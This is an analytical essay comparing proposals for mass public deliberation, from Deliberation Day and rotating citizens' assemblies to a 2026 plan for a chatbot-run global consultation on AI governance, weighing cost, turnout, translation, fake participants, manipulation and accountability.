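In *Reviving Democratic Citizenship?*, Ackerman estimates that running the facilities would cost about $2 billion if 50 to 70 million Americans came. He would move the Presidents' Day holiday from February to October so that the country would not lose another day's output. The $2 billion does not appear to include payments to participants, which at $150 each would add $7.5 billion to $10.5 billion. That turnout would be only a third to a half of the 140 million Americans who voted in 2008.

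*Who Wants To Deliberate* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) quotes the judge Richard Posner's objection that if such a day of discussion were worthwhile, "you wouldn't have to pay voters to do it". Downs's reasoning suggests a reply: the day could benefit the country by much more than it cost, yet not be worth any individual's unpaid time.

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls face-to-face deliberation by a whole population a "massive undertaking" that would probably need legislation, and proposes the Stanford platform's automated video calls instead. These would save the cost of halls and travel but would still take up participants' time.

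### Thousands of assemblies in rotation

One of two other designs Landemore compares is Mass Online Deliberation, the single huge online debate that Velikanov and Prossove proposed. In their design, software prompts randomly chosen participants to moderate, translate and rate what others have written. Landemore would give AI all of this work except the rating, which would save participants a lot of time but leave them less reason to engage with one another. Researchers have tried out the rating stage on a Finnish law about off-road traffic, but Landemore says the rest still needs a proof of concept. She also expects volunteers to be unrepresentative, as on Wikipedia, where educated white men are heavily overrepresented.

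Her other design uses many randomly selected assemblies, such as 134,000 assemblies of 500 people for the 67 million inhabitants of France. A country could not easily hold that many at once, but it could spread them over a lifetime. To give everyone one turn over 50 years, a country of 50 million would need 100,000 assemblies of 500, which is 2,000 a year, or about 38 a week. One million people, 2 percent of the population, would take part each year. If each spent forty hours and received $500, as in Snohomish, the payments would total $500 million a year, or $10 per inhabitant.

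The organisers would have to remove people from the draw once they had served. If they instead drew from the whole population every year, each person would have a 2 percent chance of being chosen each year, and 36 percent of people would still not have served after 50 years.

This is affordable, but with one turn in 50 years, most people would have no part in any particular decision. Even if all 2,000 assemblies spent a year on the same question, 98 percent of the population would not take part. Landemore suggests 10 to 15 percent as a threshold for mass deliberation. Reaching it would take 10,000 to 15,000 assemblies, or five to seven and a half years of the whole programme, for one question. If the assemblies instead took 2,000 different questions, each would go to an ordinary mini-public, and Lafont's objection to deferring to strangers would apply every time.

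Repeating an assembly can also test whether its conclusion depends on chance. The sociologist Dominique Schnapper argues that even the same group of people might reach a different conclusion if somebody else spoke first. Landemore answers that organisers could run several assemblies on one question and see whether they converge. In France's Great National Debate, 12 of 18 regional assemblies asked for a new form of democratic governance for the green transition. This is weak evidence against Schnapper's claim because the assemblies had all followed the same national debate, but ten or twenty independent assemblies could test it properly. If they agreed, another thousand would be unlikely to change the conclusion, so the case for holding them would depend on the value of taking part.

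### A consultation through chatbots

In August 2026, Landemore published a plan for a worldwide debate about what people want AI to do and who should govern it. She would prefer a global process of in-person assemblies but fears there may not be time, so she proposes a faster process with three tiers. Each later tier can correct the earlier ones.

The plan begins with a consultation in which the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which each have roughly a billion monthly users, would have their chatbots ask the public the same questions. Within months, models would turn the answers into a short statement, with separate results for each region. AI facilitators would then help people discuss the statement with one another online in real time. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the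 earlier text.

The opening consultation is technically realistic. Landemore reports that Anthropic had an AI interview almost 81,000 users of Claude in 2025 about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews covered 159 countries and 70 languages and took place in a single week. Matching this would have required more than 1,600 human interviewers, each holding ten conversations a day for five days.

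But the 81,000 people were all Claude users, made up about one in 100,000 of the world's population, and talked only to Claude. A translator who feared losing work to AI could not hear from or reply to a patient who relied on it to understand a doctor. Enríquez and colleagues divide online deliberation into four stages: collecting people's views, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis. A mass interview collects views, may prompt some reflection, and supplies material for a synthesis, but it omits the exchange. If Landemore's plan ran out of time or money after the consultation, it would have produced only a very large survey.

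Landemore accepts that the first text would have limited legitimacy because chatbot users don't represent humanity. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect text. But a first draft also shapes later discussion, so people who have never used a chatbot would join a debate whose topics others had already chosen.

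The table compares the designs. Its figures for the rotating assemblies assume Snohomish's hours and payments. Landemore gives no costs for her designs.

| Design | Whom each person talks with | Time per person | Cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation Day | Fourteen others, then party representatives in a larger assembly | One day per election | About $2 billion, plus $7.5 billion to $10.5 billion in payments | Voters, by secret ballot |
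| Mass Online Deliberation | The whole community, through software | As much as each person chooses | No estimate | Elected officials, if they adopt the results |
| Rotating assemblies (50 million people) | Members of an assembly of 500 | Forty hours in 50 years | $500 million a year in payments, plus staff and venues | Elected officials, if they adopt the results |
| 2026 plan: consultation | A chatbot | Not fixed | No estimate | Nobody, since the text is an interim draft |
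| 2026 plan: live online deliberation | Other participants | Not fixed | No estimate | Nobody, since assemblies can still replace the text |
| 2026 plan: citizens' assemblies | Members of the same assembly | Not fixed | No estimate | A global assembly, whose text binds no government |

### Would people come?

All of these designs fail if people don't take part. In 2006, Neblo and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans whether they would like to join a session where citizens discuss public issues, and 83 percent were at least somewhat interested. The researchers randomly varied the offer. People were more interested if a member of Congress would attend or if they would receive $25, but whether the session lasted an hour or a day made no clear difference, perhaps because people find it hard to imagine the inconvenience of a hypothetical event.

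The numbers were lower when the invitations were real. In 13 congressional districts, the researchers invited people to an hour-long online discussion of immigration with their own member of Congress. Sixty-five percent agreed, and 34 percent of those given a place turned up. At those rates, about 22 percent of the people invited would attend. People with jobs were less likely to accept, which supports Vlahos's view that working hours keep people out of politics. Attending also took only an hour at home, far less than the forty hours required for an assembly.

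The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse explain low turnout more pessimistically, arguing that most Americans dislike politics, take part only to keep corrupt politicians in check, and would prefer to withdraw if they could trust their leaders. Neblo and colleagues tested this by asking 404 people how their interest in politics would change if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, or more. Sixty-two percent said they would be more interested in a cleaner system and less interested in a dirtier one, while only 8 percent showed the pattern Hibbing and Theiss-Morse predict. Younger people, people on low incomes and racial minorities were also more interested than others in the hypothetical sessions, the reverse of the usual pattern in party politics.

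All these figures come from Americans on web survey panels. They exclude people who never answer surveys, who may well be less willing to attend a discussion. The surveys are also twenty years old and do not cover AI.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested in their German experiment whether using AI affects people's willingness to deliberate. They described tasks such as summarising contributions or checking facts, and told participants at random that either AI or a human moderator would do them. On a scale from 1 to 7, interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when AI was to do the task. The average difference was small, but people who worried about AI's risks were noticeably less willing, while those who saw large benefits in it showed no reluctance. A national deliberation run by AI could therefore lose many of AI's critics before it began, which would be particularly damaging if the subject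 were AI itself.

The German respondents disliked having AI summarise, organise and combine arguments, the tasks a discussion among millions would most need it to do. They had no such objection to AI fact-checkers. The sample came from an online panel, and only about 2 percent of it was over 75. Respondents were also reacting to a description. Tessler and colleagues point out that people who had used AI mediators usually liked the process and felt they had influenced the outcome, although they had all agreed to take part.

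### Help with deciding, but not a substitute

The ninth round of Global Dialogues, a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they wanted AI involved in community decisions. Half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they made the decision. Another 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4 percent wanted another person to. Seventy-seven percent said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household.

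Such reports would be cheap to produce, and they might bring in people who don't see how a policy affects them. They could also encourage people to think only about their own interests. A household on the closed road might learn from its report that it would have less traffic noise, and come to the meeting without having considered the baker.

The survey found much less support for letting AI shape the outcome. Thirty-eight percent would use AI to look for common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5 percent would base new policies or rules on the common ground it found. This suggests that a plan to turn an AI-drafted statement directly into law would have little support. Holding a vote on the statement might make it more acceptable, since most respondents objected to giving up the decision, not to getting help with it.

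Respondents were online and mostly urban, and 67 percent were under 35, so the survey largely misses older people, rural people and people without reliable internet access. This may be one reason they were friendlier to AI than the Germans were.

None of these figures shows whether people would accept a result they had argued against. Landemore cites encouraging evidence from Ireland, where about two-thirds of voters supported legalising abortion in a 2018 referendum, about the same share as in the citizens' assembly that had considered it. In France, pollsters found majority support for 13 of the climate convention's 14 main proposals. These assemblies reached conclusions that most of the public already liked or came to like. A harder test would be a result that most people disliked at first, such as the Japanese panel's turn against individually funded pensions.

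### Real people, counted once

Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues warn in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) that AI is making it harder to tell people from machines online, and that attempts to do so can conflict with privacy and free speech. Older safeguards no longer work. For example, Ackerman once suggested asking readers to type a few random words to prevent software from claiming public money meant for journalism, but any current AI model can type them.

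Fake participants can gain influence even in a system designed to be fair. Suppose 100,000 people contribute to a consultation that publishes five statements and guarantees one to any like-minded fifth of the participants. Somebody who adds 25,000 fake accounts controls a fifth of the enlarged total of 125,000, so the fairness rule guarantees them a statement.

Meeting in person is still the best protection against fake or duplicate participants. Staff at a Deliberation Day could check each arrival against the electoral roll, and a citizens' assembly can invite people by post and check their identity at the door. For an online discussion, a public authority could issue each person one digital credential. Cryptography would let a website confirm that a credential was genuine and unused without revealing whose it was.

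Requiring official documents to get a credential would exclude the many people who have none. A corrupt authority could also issue credentials to people who don't exist, and real people could sell theirs. Even a valid credential can't show who wrote a contribution. In the Global Dialogues survey, 31 percent of people were comfortable having AI generate their arguments. Another participant might then spend five minutes answering an argument that its supposed author had never considered, even though no one had committed fraud.

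### Being understood in another language

Landemore describes a European Deliberative Poll that needed many interpreters because participants spoke at least 23 languages. Twenty-three languages make 253 possible pairs, so even a modest group can include people who have no available interpreter between them. Machine translation removes most of the need for interpreters, and speech recognition could let people who can't read or type take part.

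AI translation works least well for the people who need it most, because models learn from text and thousands of languages have very little of it. A rice farmer who speaks one of these languages would also find it hard to notice a mistake, since they can't read the translation. Translating the message back into the farmer's language and reading it aloud would let them catch many errors, but not those that the second translation happens to reverse.

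Even an accurate translation can leave a listener confused. Landemore draws on Nicole Doerr's research on "political translators", who explain the inequalities behind what people say and speak up for those with less power. An AI could add such explanations, but it would then be taking sides in a small way, and somebody would have to decide when it should. Goldberg and colleagues also note that poor and rural people and speakers of minority languages have less access to digital technology. Translation doesn't help people without phones, so organisers would still need to hold local meetings where someone can type in what they say.

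### Who runs the software and chooses the question

Landemore's 2026 plan has a conflict of interest. AI companies would ask the public how to govern AI companies, and their own models would interpret the answers. A company could benefit without falsifying anything by asking which tasks people want AI to help with and not asking whether development should slow down.

Her suggestion of having several models discuss the results would not remove the conflict because, as she admits, a few companies would still control them all. A stronger arrangement would put an independent public body in charge of the questions and instructions, require it to publish them, and treat the companies as suppliers. The body could also assign models from different developers to discussion groups at random. If groups with one model ended up five points more favourable to a policy than groups with another, at least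 one of the models would be influencing people. A gap that large is realistic, because AI facilitators had effects of up to about that size in Parisi and colleagues' experiment.

Random assignment would not reveal a bias that all the models share, so some groups should have human moderators for comparison. The independent body also needs protection from the government. According to Landemore, the French government sidelined the public body it had first asked to organise the Great National Debate.

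Setting the agenda is difficult even without AI. Deliberation Day would focus on two to four issues, and party politicians would open the discussion and answer questions. Participants could ask about something else, but if all the main parties preferred to avoid a subject, the politicians would have little reason to give a useful answer. A randomly selected panel could choose some of the issues in advance. That would weaken the parties' control, but the panel would need time and advice, and its advisers would gain influence.

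### Protection from manipulation

Random selection and random seating make it hard for an organised group to dominate a discussion. If campaigners make up 5 percent of those who attend a Deliberation Day, the chance that they form a majority in any one group of fifteen is about one in five million. With 50 million participants, this would probably happen in no more than one or two groups. But in an open online forum, the same campaigners can all join one thread. Goldberg and colleagues note that on platforms designed to maximise engagement, small numbers of extreme but very active users can crowd out the moderate majority.

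Seating plans can't protect people from what they hear before or after the event. The review in The New York Review of Books predicts that politicians would try to corrupt a Deliberation Day. It cites California, where the powerful took over the popular initiatives and recall votes that progressives had introduced to control them. Ackerman and Fishkin believe that opponents and well-prepared voters would expose a dishonest candidate. Such exposure would work better against false claims that both sides can check than against large numbers of personalised messages that opponents never see.

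Whoever runs the event could also misuse it. Ackerman and Fishkin ask what would stop the government from turning the holiday into a programme of political education. They think safeguards could make this fear unrealistic in established Western democracies, but a design for the whole world would also have to work in countries without free elections. People there might reasonably assume that the state was listening and say what it wanted to hear.

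AI interviews make this worse because they leave a complete record of each person's political views. The secret ballot ended open vote-buying in the United States because party bosses could no longer see how people voted, but people in a discussion have to reveal their opinions to someone. The organisers could delete names and recordings quickly and let people contribute under a pseudonym, but this would make it harder to investigate fake participants or check a summary against what people said.

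### A duty to answer

In the Global Dialogues survey, 48.7 percent of respondents said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. Better software will not persuade them otherwise unless taking part has some effect. Consistent with this, Neblo and colleagues found that people are keener to attend when a member of Congress will be present.

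Voluntary promises to act on public input have a poor record. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. Landemore reports that it was less biased in some areas than the company's standard model. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from the model itself. OpenAI also funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input, but Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never led to anything on the scale the company could support. Goldberg and colleagues find similar problems in public bodies, where exercises often end as one-off experiments when staff leave, governments change or nobody has the will to use the results.

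Deliberation Day has the simplest remedy, since an election follows it and politicians who ignore the voters can lose their jobs. For assemblies, a law could require the government to publish a reply to every recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons for each rejection, and require parliament to vote on the most important ones. Participants could then meet again to judge whether the reply had dealt with their reasons. But officials can comply with a stock paragraph, and they would be tempted to if they had many recommendations to answer. If each of 2,000 assemblies a year made 35 recommendations, as Snohomish's did, the government would have to write 70,000 replies. It could answer similar recommendations together, but only if the software that grouped them did not hide an unusual one.

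There is no world parliament that a global deliberation could bind to its conclusions. Landemore compares the text she hopes it would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She suggests that governments and companies that refused to cooperate could lose access to joint safety research, computing power or chips. This might work against a country that has to buy its chips abroad, but it would be much less of a threat to the few governments and companies that control the supply, whose decisions about AI matter most.
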